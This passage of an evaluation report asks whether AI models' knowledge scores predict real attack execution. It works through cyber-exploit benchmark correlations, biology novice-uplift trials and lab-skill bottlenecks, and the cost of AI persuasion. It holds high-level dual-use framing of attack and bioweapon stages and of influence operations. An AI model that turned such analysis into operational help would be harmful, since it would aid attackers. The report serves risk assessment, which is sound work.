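|---|---|---|
| A | 83% | 0% |
| B | 84% | 5% |
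| C | 85% | 20% |
| D | 86% | 50% |
| E | 87% | 80% |

The rank correlation here is 1, which means the two tests put the models in the same order; it would be −1 if the orders were opposite. But capability thresholds concern levels, so a company needs more than a ranking, and it can infer almost nothing about its model's execution score from a discovery score of about 85%. With 100 flaws, chance alone can move a discovery score by about 7 points in either direction, which is more than the gap between A and E.

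The table also doesn't show how many attacks a model would complete alone, because that depends on whether the flaws it finds are the ones it can exploit. For model C, the number could be anywhere from 5 to 20.

In CyberBinGym, Wijayadi and colleagues found that the three agents ranked in the same order on recovery and exploitation, but scores on the two stages differed by 64 to 79 percentage points.

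### The case for prediction

Models that do well on one test often do well on others. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks by running ten models on 48,662 questions, divided into 23 tasks. Using principal component analysis, they found that a single weighted combination of the scores accounted for 95.25% of the variation. They conclude that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones along one dimension, so more tasks add little information.

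All 23 tasks consist of questions with written answers, so the result doesn't show that the same dimension covers execution. It may not even show that a model's score on one task predicts its score on another. Berriche and colleagues describe a 23-by-10 table of tasks by models and say they standardised its columns, which would normally be the models. If they standardised by model, the dominant factor means that the ten models score poorly on the same tasks, not that the same models do well on every task.

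Some evidence also suggests that scores on knowledge tests predict success on tasks that require action. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, combined scores on two question-answering tests, MMLU and GPQA, into one measure of knowledge and compared it with success on 40 customer-service tasks, in which the model had to act over many turns. Across 20 models, the rank correlation was 0.60. In typical data, a correlation of that size means the more knowledgeable model is also the better agent in about 71% of pairs. With only 20 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

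The best evidence for prediction comes from a method designed for it. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tried to predict scores on four expensive agent benchmarks from 100 cheap test questions. They took 14 models, set one aside, and used the other 13 to choose the most informative questions from 19 existing benchmarks. They then fitted a formula that gives each question a weight,

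predicted score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

where each x is the model's score on one question. Finally, they applied the formula to the model they had set aside, and repeated the process for all 14.

| Agent benchmark | What the agent does | Average error (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers questions using the web and other tools | 5.77 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes software bugs | 2.09 | 0.67 |
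| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixes bugs reported with images | 2.23 | 0.89 |
| SWT-bench | Writes tests that expose bugs | 5.12 | 0.89 |

The average error was 3.8 points, and the questions cost less than 1% as much as the full agent tests. Of all the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified had the most accurate score predictions but the least accurate predicted ranking. This is probably because the models' scores on it are close together, so a guess near the middle is never far off but the exact order is hard to predict.

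The formula can predict a skill without measuring it. Of the 100 questions chosen to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, 65 tested the understanding of images, even though the benchmark's bug reports are plain text. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models can already do the coding, so coding questions no longer separate them. This kind of association could easily fail for a new sort of model, and they acknowledge that errors may grow when a model differs from those used to build the formula.

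This matters a lot for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators worry most about models that can do things earlier models couldn't. The method also requires a group of models whose scores on the expensive test are already known. None of its four target tests covers cyberattacks.

### The case against

The audit by Berriche and colleagues also contains evidence on the other side. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, two of the eight benchmarks, both ask models to rate the severity of vulnerabilities and to work out which group carried out an attack. The ten models ranked quite differently on the two versions. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, was 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attribution. Tau is the share of pairs of models that two tests put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ten models make 45 pairs, so, if no models tied, the severity tests disagreed about 16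 of them:

(29 − 16) / 45 ≈ 0.29

Berriche and colleagues attribute this disagreement largely to different scoring rules. For example, only one of the two attribution tests gives credit for naming a related group. If two tests of the same skill can agree this poorly, a weak correlation between discovery and execution wouldn't prove that they are separate abilities.

Other comparisons find little connection between scores on general tests and scores on agent tests. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) used published scores for up to a dozen models to compare tests of knowledge, mathematics and short coding problems with tests in which models fix software, use a command line or serve customers. Most of the correlations were weak, and more than half were negative. Six models with nearly identical scores on MMLU (86 to 88) differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

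The comparison probably understates the connection. Qin and colleagues ran the general tests on base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions and act as agents, but ran the agent tests on the finished versions. Differences in that later training could have changed how the models ranked.

Qin and colleagues then used records of successful agent runs to build cheap test questions. They cut each record off at some point and asked the base model to pick the next step or write the next command. Scores on these questions correlated strongly with SWE-bench Verified scores, though for a smaller set of models. *AgentVQA* (2026), a test of how agents use images, shows a similar pattern. Its model rankings correlated at only 0.44 to 0.67 with rankings on three general tests, but its spatial planning section correlated at 0.895 with an interactive test of physical tasks. A cheap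 test seems to predict agent performance much better when its questions closely resemble the agent's work.

In cybersecurity, the usual comparison is between knowing and doing. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, tested models on security questions and on hands-on exercises. They summarise the results as 70–89% on knowledge and 20–50% on execution. Both ranges leave out some results, since GPT-5 scored 61% on one knowledge test and 60% on the cyber ranges. Four models have scores on both kinds of test:

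| Model | CyberMetric (questions) | SecEval (questions) | Cybench (hands-on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89% | 72% | 31% |
| alias0 | 88% | 78% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 70% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 71% | 10% |

The CyberMetric scores differ by at most 2 points, while the Cybench scores differ by up to 21. GPT-5 did worst on both sets of questions but second best on the exercises. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that security knowledge doesn't imply the ability to attack or defend, and *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about hacking exercises.

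The figures show that a model's knowledge score is a bad guide to how high its hands-on score will be. Four models are far too few to show whether the two scores are correlated, and two of them, alias0 and alias1, come from the company that built the benchmark.

### What distorts the correlations

Saturation hides relationships that exist. When every model scores between 82% and 86% on a test, as several did on CyberGym, the differences that remain are partly noise. Suppose that the correlation between two stages is r across a wide range of models, and that an evaluator then looks only at the strongest ones, whose discovery scores vary less. If u is the spread that remains, as a fraction of the original spread, and the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation falls to

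ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.8 falls to about 0.32 when the spread of scores shrinks to a quarter of its original size, even though the underlying relationship is the same. This probably applies to the six models that scored 86 to 88 on MMLU.

Scores can also cluster well below the maximum. In *POMA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave four models verified facts about known flaws and rated how executable their attack code was. All four scored between 0.755 and 0.780. Each model was run only once, and Zhang and colleagues sensibly declined to rank them.

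Correlations in small samples can be due to chance. In a comparison of seven models, Wang and colleagues initially found that those better at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents' work seemed less safe when acting as agents themselves, with a correlation of −0.64. When they extended the comparison to 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. They then drew random groups of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Many comparisons of discovery with execution involve fewer than seven models.

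Even a sample of 18 models provides less information than 18 independent models would, because many of them are closely related. When Wang and colleagues left out one developer's models at a time, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. Models from different companies also resemble each other. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance.

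A shared trend over time has the opposite effect from saturation, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. Suppose three models from 2024 score 20%, 25% and 30% on discovery and 10%, 5% and 0% on execution, and three from 2026 score 70%, 75% and 80% on discovery and 60%, 55% and 50% on execution. The linear correlation is 0.95 across all six models but −1 within each year. An evaluator who trusted the overall correlation and used discovery scores to rank the 2026 models on execution would get the order exactly backwards.

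In Anthropic's tests on open-source projects, scores on one stage may not fully predict scores on the other. Its newer models have generally improved at both stages, but of the three newest, the one with the lowest crash rate (by about a point) took full control of the most targets.

One check is to repeat the analysis among models of a similar age. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, split its 53 models at October 2024 and found its main patterns in both halves. The drawback is that each half contains fewer models. A forecast of what next year's models will do can reasonably rely on the trend over time, but that trend can't show whether a model that is unusually good at discovery for its time will also be unusually good at execution.

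Differences in set-up can outweigh differences between models. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on one benchmark because the limit on answer length was so low that the company's system rejected every request, and the grader then marked the error messages as answers. With a slightly higher limit, it scored 81.4%. Another model gave only two valid answers to 1,000 questions, but scored 100% because both were correct and the benchmark counted only valid answers.

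Berriche and colleagues then standardised the procedures and compared each benchmark's new ranking with its original one. The rank correlations ranged from −0.47 to 0.73. A benchmark whose ranking changes this much when its procedures are standardised is unlikely to predict scores on a different stage well.

The scoring rule alone can also change a correlation. Wang and colleagues scored the same judgements about agents' behaviour in several ways. Models' MMLU scores correlated at 0.76 with their F1 scores, but only at 0.16 with the share of harmless records they labelled safe. A model that labelled every record unsafe would get an F1 of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Cichoń and Dmitruk found the same weakness in tests of flaw recognition.

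When a test requires a model to act, the score also depends on the surrounding software. Zhang and colleagues cite CyberGym scores for GLM-5.1 of 84.0% in one agent framework and 68.7% in another. If an evaluator took a discovery score from the better framework and an execution score from the worse one, some of the gap between them would come from the frameworks rather than the stages.

The last obstacle is a long run of zeros. The formula for a long attack, pⁿ, produces one even when a model's success rate per step rises steadily, as in this example of a ten-step exploit:

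| Success per step | Complete exploits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

On a test with 40 flaws, a model would probably produce no exploits if it succeeded at each step 50% of the time, one at 70%, and about 14 at 90%. An evaluator who had tested only the weaker models might conclude that skill at single steps is unrelated to execution, even though execution scores would rise sharply above 70%.

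In the ExploitBench results from May 2026, the number of flaws a model triggered and the number that gave it some control inside the sandbox have a rank correlation of about 0.8 across the six models in the earlier table. Any correlation with full code execution depends on Mythos Preview alone, because the other five models scored zero.

Partial credit can show progress that pass counts miss. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 17 of 55 hacking exercises at the stage of choosing a strategy and none at the stage of writing the attack. Its average score fell much less, from 0.495 to 0.295, because it still partly completed many tasks at the later stage.

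Real abilities can also jump from one model size to the next. Qin and colleagues tested four sizes of the Qwen3 model on questions drawn from software work. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 24%, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 39%, and the two larger models both scored about 42%. A straight line through the first two scores would badly overestimate the other two.

### Discovery and execution on the same tasks

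No published study appears to report a correlation between discovery and execution scores for the same models on the same tasks. The closest is *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on authorised break-ins. The researchers built 12 vulnerable systems, divided each attack into stages and tested nine models on every stage except the initial collection of information. At each stage, the model received the experts' answer to the previous stage, so an early mistake couldn't lower a later score.

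Three of the stages are relevant here. In weakness gathering, a model searches for weaknesses that might affect the target and is scored on how much its list overlaps with the experts' list. In attack decision-making, it rates weaknesses as candidates to attack next, which is close to what this report calls prioritising. In exploit generation, it must write a working attack.

| Model | Gathering weaknesses | Choosing what to attack | Working exploits |
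|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

These scores give a rank correlation of almost exactly zero between gathering weaknesses and writing working exploits. Claude 3.7 was the best at gathering weaknesses and tied for the worst at writing exploits, while DeepSeek-R1 was nearly the reverse. Without Claude 3.7, the correlation rises to about 0.3. Choosing what to attack correlates more strongly with writing exploits, at about 0.57.

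With nine models, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true value from about −0.66 to +0.66, so these scores can't rule out a fairly strong positive or negative link. The models are also old, and gathering weaknesses here mostly means looking up known problems rather than finding new flaws in code.

The published scores may also contain an error. For six of the nine models, the rate of working exploits is identical to the rate of successfully revised scripts, which Yang and colleagues list as a separate stage. Their average for working exploits matches the individual scores, so if they copied some numbers by mistake, the revision scores are more likely to be wrong.

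Evidence on correlation across tasks is just as limited, because measuring it requires results for every flaw at both stages. Liang and colleagues had such results for 72 flaws, but for only one attack system, and those results suggest a link between the stages only among the 13 indirect flaws.

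## Biology, from answering questions to laboratory work

A model can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself because every step happens on computers, but a biological attack requires laboratory work, which a person or a robot has to do. Most biological evaluations therefore test what a model knows about laboratory work, and only a few studies measure whether that knowledge helps people do that work.

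### Five stages, mostly tested with questions

OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Ideation is the closest to discovery, and the other four belong to execution.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a set of long-answer questions about all five stages, written with Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience of dangerous biological agents. An AI model graded the answers, and OpenAI checked its grading with a biosecurity expert. A version of GPT-5 that would not refuse requests seemed able to bring together information about every stage. Question-and-answer tests can therefore cover the whole chain, including execution, but only in writing, and being able to explain a step does not guarantee being able to carry it out.

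Most of the questions that OpenAI now uses concern laboratory work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, lists four question sets for judging whether a model could help a novice, and the long-answer set is no longer among them. Three of the four test whether a model can work out why an experiment went wrong. The fourth has 60 multiple-choice questions on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. It is the only set that covers all five stages.

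OpenAI compares each score with a mark set by human experts. It gives these results for three of the sets:

| Question set | Expert mark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The last row shows how much refusals matter. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right and refused or didn't fully answer another 16. Counting all 16 as correct gives an upper limit of 90%. If Astra had answered those 16 as accurately as the other 44, it would have scored about 86%, still above the experts' mark.

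Three of Astra's four scores are above the experts' marks once OpenAI adjusts for refusals, so Astra must also have beaten the mark on the remaining set, TroubleshootingBench. For this set, scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves that are not available online, then wrote three questions about each. Astra beat the experts' mark on unpublished procedures but not on published ones, which is a little surprising. However, the experts also found the unpublished procedures harder, and the mark for that set was only 36.4%.

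### The Virology Capabilities Test

The virology questions come from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures expert troubleshooting knowledge. SecureBio is an independent group that evaluates AI models for biological risks. Virologists who had a PhD or were working towards one wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and gives four to ten statements. The model must pick every true statement and no false ones. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test excludes explicitly hazardous material.

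The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. That sounds low for experts, but the scoring rule gives no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose a question has six statements and a person judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others. Then

P(whole question correct) = q⁶

An expert who judges 78% of statements correctly would score about 22%, and a model that judges 91% correctly would score about 56%, roughly Astra's score. On these assumptions, Astra is only 13 percentage points better than the experts at judging a single statement, even though its score is two and a half times their average.

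Models overtook human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) some time ago. In the summer of 2025, SecureBio measured OpenAI's o3 at 42.0% and GPT-5 at 41.4%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026. Sol also scored higher than any individual human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests. Small differences between published VCT scores don't mean much because the versions vary. OpenAI used 350 questions in 2025 and 322 in 2026, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* counts 279.

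### Two trials with novices

A high VCT score shows that a model knows things a novice doesn't. Uplift trials test whether the novice benefits from using the model. Two groups published such trials in February 2026, both comparing people who had mid-2025 AI models and the internet with people who had only the internet.

| | Computer-based study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
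| Comparison group | Internet only | Internet only |
| Tasks | Eight sets of biology problems | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks |
| Main measure | Accuracy | Completing three core tasks |
| Result without a model | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Result with a model | Over 17% | 5.2% |

The computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), included ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy. They answered written and multiple-choice questions for two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. The other 47 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on longer design and coding problems, usually one each, either with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours, and participants could consult several models and compare the answers.

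Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high.

On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without a model and 27.7% with one, compared with 22.2% for experts. Under the six-statement assumption, novices judged about 61% of statements correctly without a model and about 81% with one, where random guessing would get 50%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, but the experts worked under tighter limits, with 15 to 30 minutes per question.

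Models made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, a long virology design problem. Participants scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. All participants had received the published paper behind the problem, so they had to interpret it rather than find it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why the models' advantage disappeared. If so, much of the models' help on the other sets may have come from finding the right information, which is less useful to someone who already has it. This is a weak test of the idea, because participants accidentally missed part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

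The large gains on the question sets also come from only ten people. Each worked both with and without models, which removes differences in ability from the comparison, but ten other people might have used the models better or worse.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and 76 to have only the internet. The companies' safety filters were off. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and received safety training but no lessons in technique. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used a model.

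The five tasks were accurate handling of liquids, cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), production of a harmless virus, and a measurement of genetic material. The main outcome was success at all of the middle three. Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

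The clearest gain was in cell culture, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without. If models made no difference, chance alone would produce an advantage at least this large about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 2.5% of the time. People with models also finished this task about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. But Hong and colleagues compared the groups on several tasks, so one promising difference is only moderate evidence.

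Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimate that models raise success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and they put the chance that models help at all at about 86%. They also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the model group than of the other group completed each step, except the final step of the cloning task.

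These gains barely affected the main outcome because cell culture wasn't the bottleneck. Of the 42 people without models who succeeded at cell culture, only 5 completed all three core tasks, or about 12%. If models had improved cell culture and nothing else, the completion rate would have been

0.688 × 0.119 ≈ 0.082

This is about 6 people in a group of 77 instead of 5. Even a real improvement in cell culture would have barely changed the final count.

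Hong and colleagues conclude that strong scores on knowledge tests may overstate how much models help in a physical laboratory. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. If models had raised the odds of completing the core tasks 4.16 times, as they did for accuracy in the computer-based study, about 17 of the 77 people would have finished. That would be 3.4 times the success rate without models, which is above the 2.62 upper limit of the trial's confidence interval. The two studies used different people and tasks, so their effects need not match exactly. Still, anyone who assumed that the gain in the computer-based study would carry over to the laboratory would have greatly overestimated how much models helped there.

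### The argument from tacit knowledge

The usual explanation for this gap is tacit knowledge. A beginner can read that cells should look healthy but still be unable to tell a healthy culture from a dying one. People learn this by practising, often alongside someone who already knows how. If text conveys such skills badly, a model can add to a novice's knowledge without much improving their ability to do the work, and execution remains the bottleneck however high the model scores.

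Some of what Hong and colleagues observed fits this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos can demonstrate a technique instead of only describing it. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with access to models came to think the models helped less, while people without access came to think models would have helped more.

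The questions in knowledge tests also differ from those a novice asks. An expert who writes a VCT question has already noticed that something is wrong, picked out the relevant details and described them in technical language. A novice has to do all this before a model can give a useful answer. Hong and colleagues add that a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

Other results from the same trial fit the tacit-knowledge argument less well. Experts expected cell culture to depend heavily on tacit skill, because it requires sterile technique and judging cells by eye. But more than half of the people without models succeeded at it, many more than Hong and colleagues had anticipated, and it was also the task where models seemed to help most. Participants struggled much more with molecular cloning, which requires planning and analysis as well as manual work. People with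 models asked for their first materials sooner than the others, but they chose correctly no more often, because the models frequently gave them wrong information. Models with better knowledge could fix this problem without improving anyone's manual skills.

"Tacit knowledge" therefore seems to include both manual skill, which a written answer can't supply, and know-how that hardly anyone has written down, such as the usual reason a procedure fails. OpenAI intended its troubleshooting questions to be obscure to people without hands-on experience, but models now answer many of them as well as experts do. This know-how may have gone unwritten mainly because nobody had bothered to record it.

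The two kinds lead to different predictions about risk. OpenAI suspects that learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main bottlenecks for a novice. It therefore treats high scores on these questions as a warning, since a model could supply the missing know-how. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that models may be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge. If the bottleneck is manual skill, though, the same scores are much less worrying.

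The laboratory trial can't cleanly separate the two kinds. Participants chose which tasks to work on and when, and they could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. Differences in results between tasks therefore partly reflect who attempted them and how much time they had left.

### Reasons the laboratory trial may understate the risk

Even if a lack of tacit knowledge did hold these novices back, the result may not apply to an actual attacker with a current model, for several reasons.

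The trial had too few participants for the success rates it produced. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group, which worked without models, and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 12.0% and 27.0%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It would probably have missed a doubling, which would be a serious effect. The trial is much better evidence against the very large effects that knowledge tests might suggest.

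The models in the trial are also old. Participants started with systems such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only partway through. The best VCT scores have since risen from about 42% to 56%. That rise alone is little evidence that newer models would help more in the laboratory, because the trial gives reason to doubt that VCT scores translate into practical help. Fewer wrong answers on planning tasks like cloning, where errors held participants back, would be more relevant. Hong and colleagues note that newer models built for biology make significantly fewer errors in this kind of analysis.

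Some evidence suggests that general models have improved at laboratory methods too. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 devised changes that made one cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. This is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model can get a beginner through a procedure. The benefit may go mainly to people who already know how to work in a laboratory.

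The participants may have used the models badly. They had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, though the work included judging cells by eye. In the computer-based study, models working alone often beat novices using models, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could offer. Participants with models were also overconfident. When they were completely sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. A determined attacker might practise for months and learn to check the answers more carefully.

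However, Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how heavily people used the models and whether they succeeded at cell culture. Previous experience with AI models also made no clear difference to how much the models helped. People who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit of heavier use, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. It still suggests that using the models more wouldn't have changed the result much.

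The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the work that worries evaluators. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory, left out the effort of obtaining materials, simplified some of the tasks and let people do them separately. An attacker would have to do everything in sequence, so the trial's success rates probably overstate what the same novices could achieve alone. But a model might help with the planning and organising that the trial left out, so the trial could understate the relative benefit of having one. The trial tested only laboratory skills and gives no evidence about ideation or release.

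Time limits could matter too. People with models got further through almost every task, and some might have finished if they'd had more than eight weeks. They could also work on the tasks only during the sessions, a limit that an attacker wouldn't have.

Automated laboratories raise a more basic problem for the argument. If a robot does the manual work, a novice doesn't need manual skill and mostly has to write instructions for the machine. AI models are good at writing code, but in 2025 they weren't especially good at this kind. When SecureBio tested models on programming a laboratory robot, versions of o3 and GPT-5 that would not refuse scored 0.22 and 0.15, respectively, compared with a human baseline of 0.22. OpenAI describes this as partial support for automation that falls short of the whole job.

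A year later, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol performed strongly on all three of its tests of multi-step biological work, which include programming a laboratory robot. Sol also recovered an average of 82% of the published performance when it rebuilt biological AI tools from the scientific papers describing them. Both kinds of work happen on a computer, where models have the same advantage as in cyberattacks. Automation might remove the need for manual skill, but an attacker would still need access to an automated laboratory, and someone would have to supply the machines and deal with physical faults.

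### Assessments in the second half of 2026

The companies have become more worried since the trials. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It concluded that the model fell short of the next level, which concerns new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It did not think the model could replace the rare expert talent that the company considers the limiting factor for making new ones.

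The first of those two September judgements concerns roughly the kind of person who took part in the laboratory trial, and it seems to conflict with the trial's main result. Both can still be right, because Mythos 5.1 is more than a year newer than most of the models in the trial. A company deciding whether to add safeguards also has good reason to act before it has proof.

Virologists and biologists at SecureBio, an outside tester, worked with a version of Sol that would not refuse requests. They concluded that it also gave experts meaningful help on work with both beneficial and harmful uses, but that a human still had to make up for its limited judgement and perspective. They had no comparison group working without the model, so their assessment does not measure how large the uplift was. The novice trials can't show how much a model helps experts either, because experts already have much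 of the tacit knowledge that novices lack.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview also includes two trials of uplift, one measuring how much the model helps people with virology protocols and another based on catastrophic scenarios. Such trials can be more informative than a model's score alone because they include a person, but a trial that ends with a written plan doesn't test whether that person could carry it out in a laboratory.

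OpenAI relies on similar evidence. In August 2025, it decided to treat GPT-5 as able to help novices create serious biological threats, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence of this. In September 2026, it again described a decision as precautionary, this time on Astra. It based that decision mainly on the four question sets together with expert testing and earlier laboratory studies. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the question sets because they may be saturated, and it says further laboratory trials could still change its conclusion.

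## Persuasion, from a convincing message to a changed opinion

When the target is a person, discovery means finding a receptive audience or an argument that is likely to work. Execution means reaching people, holding their attention and changing what they believe or do. A model might pick the right argument for a group of voters and still persuade nobody if the voters never see it.

### How a person differs from a computer

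A software flaw exists before anyone finds it and can usually be exploited in every copy of the program, but an argument that convinces one person may annoy the next. A persuader also learns what works by talking to people, so much of the discovery happens during execution.

Success is also harder to observe in persuasion than in hacking. An attacker can tell when an exploit works because it gives them control of a machine. But a researcher who finds that a conversation raised support for a policy by 5 percentage points can't tell whom it persuaded. Five people in every 100 may have moved towards the policy, or 10 may have moved towards it and 5 away.

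An intruder may need to succeed only once, but a political campaign has to persuade thousands of people, so its main concern is the cost of persuading each one. Unlike a data theft, a change of opinion can also gradually reverse.

### Receiving and accepting

The usual way to divide persuasion into stages comes from the political scientist John Zaller's book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A person must first receive a message, which means coming across it and taking it in, and can then accept or reject it:

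P(opinion changes) = P(receive) × P(accept, given received)

This is the burglary formula again, and it has the same trap. Zaller argued that people who follow politics closely receive more messages but are also better at rejecting the ones that clash with their views. Take three invented groups of equal size:

| Follows politics | Receives the message | Accepts it once received | Changes opinion |
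|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Somewhat | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Closely | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

On average, half of these people receive the message. If an experiment made everybody read it, about 28% would accept it. Multiplying the two averages gives 14%, but only about 8% of people change their minds, because those who are easiest to convince are the least likely to see the message.

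Stage models of influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway the public, describe the persuader's side instead. In 2023 Ben Nimmo and Eric Hutchins, both then at Meta, published a kill chain for online operations. Hutchins had co-written Lockheed Martin's original kill chain twelve years earlier. The ten phases of the 2023 model run from acquiring accounts and disguising them, through posting to audiences, to surviving removal by the platform. The model has no phase for convincing the audience, which suits investigators, because they can see accounts and posts but not opinions. Nimmo's earlier Breakout Scale ranks operations in six categories, largely by how far they spread. The lowest category is for operations that stay within one community on one platform, and the highest is for those that provoke a policy response or calls for violence.

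*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that nearly all earlier studies of AI persuasion measured acceptance among people the researchers had already recruited, and ignored the cost of getting anyone to listen.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues measured acceptance in two experiments. In the first, 5,198 people watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher argue that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, or discussed that policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teacher and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points five weeks later. Whether the chatbot presented itself as an AI or a human made no clear difference.

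The second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second campaign ads, with 5,267 participants and three issues. The chatbot again had no advantage, and the ads did slightly better on one of the two measures.

Chen and colleagues then added the cost of reception:

cost per persuaded person = cost per person reached ÷ share of those reached who are persuaded

For ordinary campaigning, they used YouTube ads that viewers can't skip. Campaign practitioners put the price at about $50 per thousand showings, or 5 cents each. Viewers at home pay less attention than people in a paid survey, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the experimental effect would survive. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, which cut the lasting effect from 5 points to 0.05:

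$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100

For the chatbot, they recruited people in three ways and assumed that the full 5-point effect would remain. A person counted as "reached" if they typed at least one message.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Share persuaded | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
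| Chatbot, paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |

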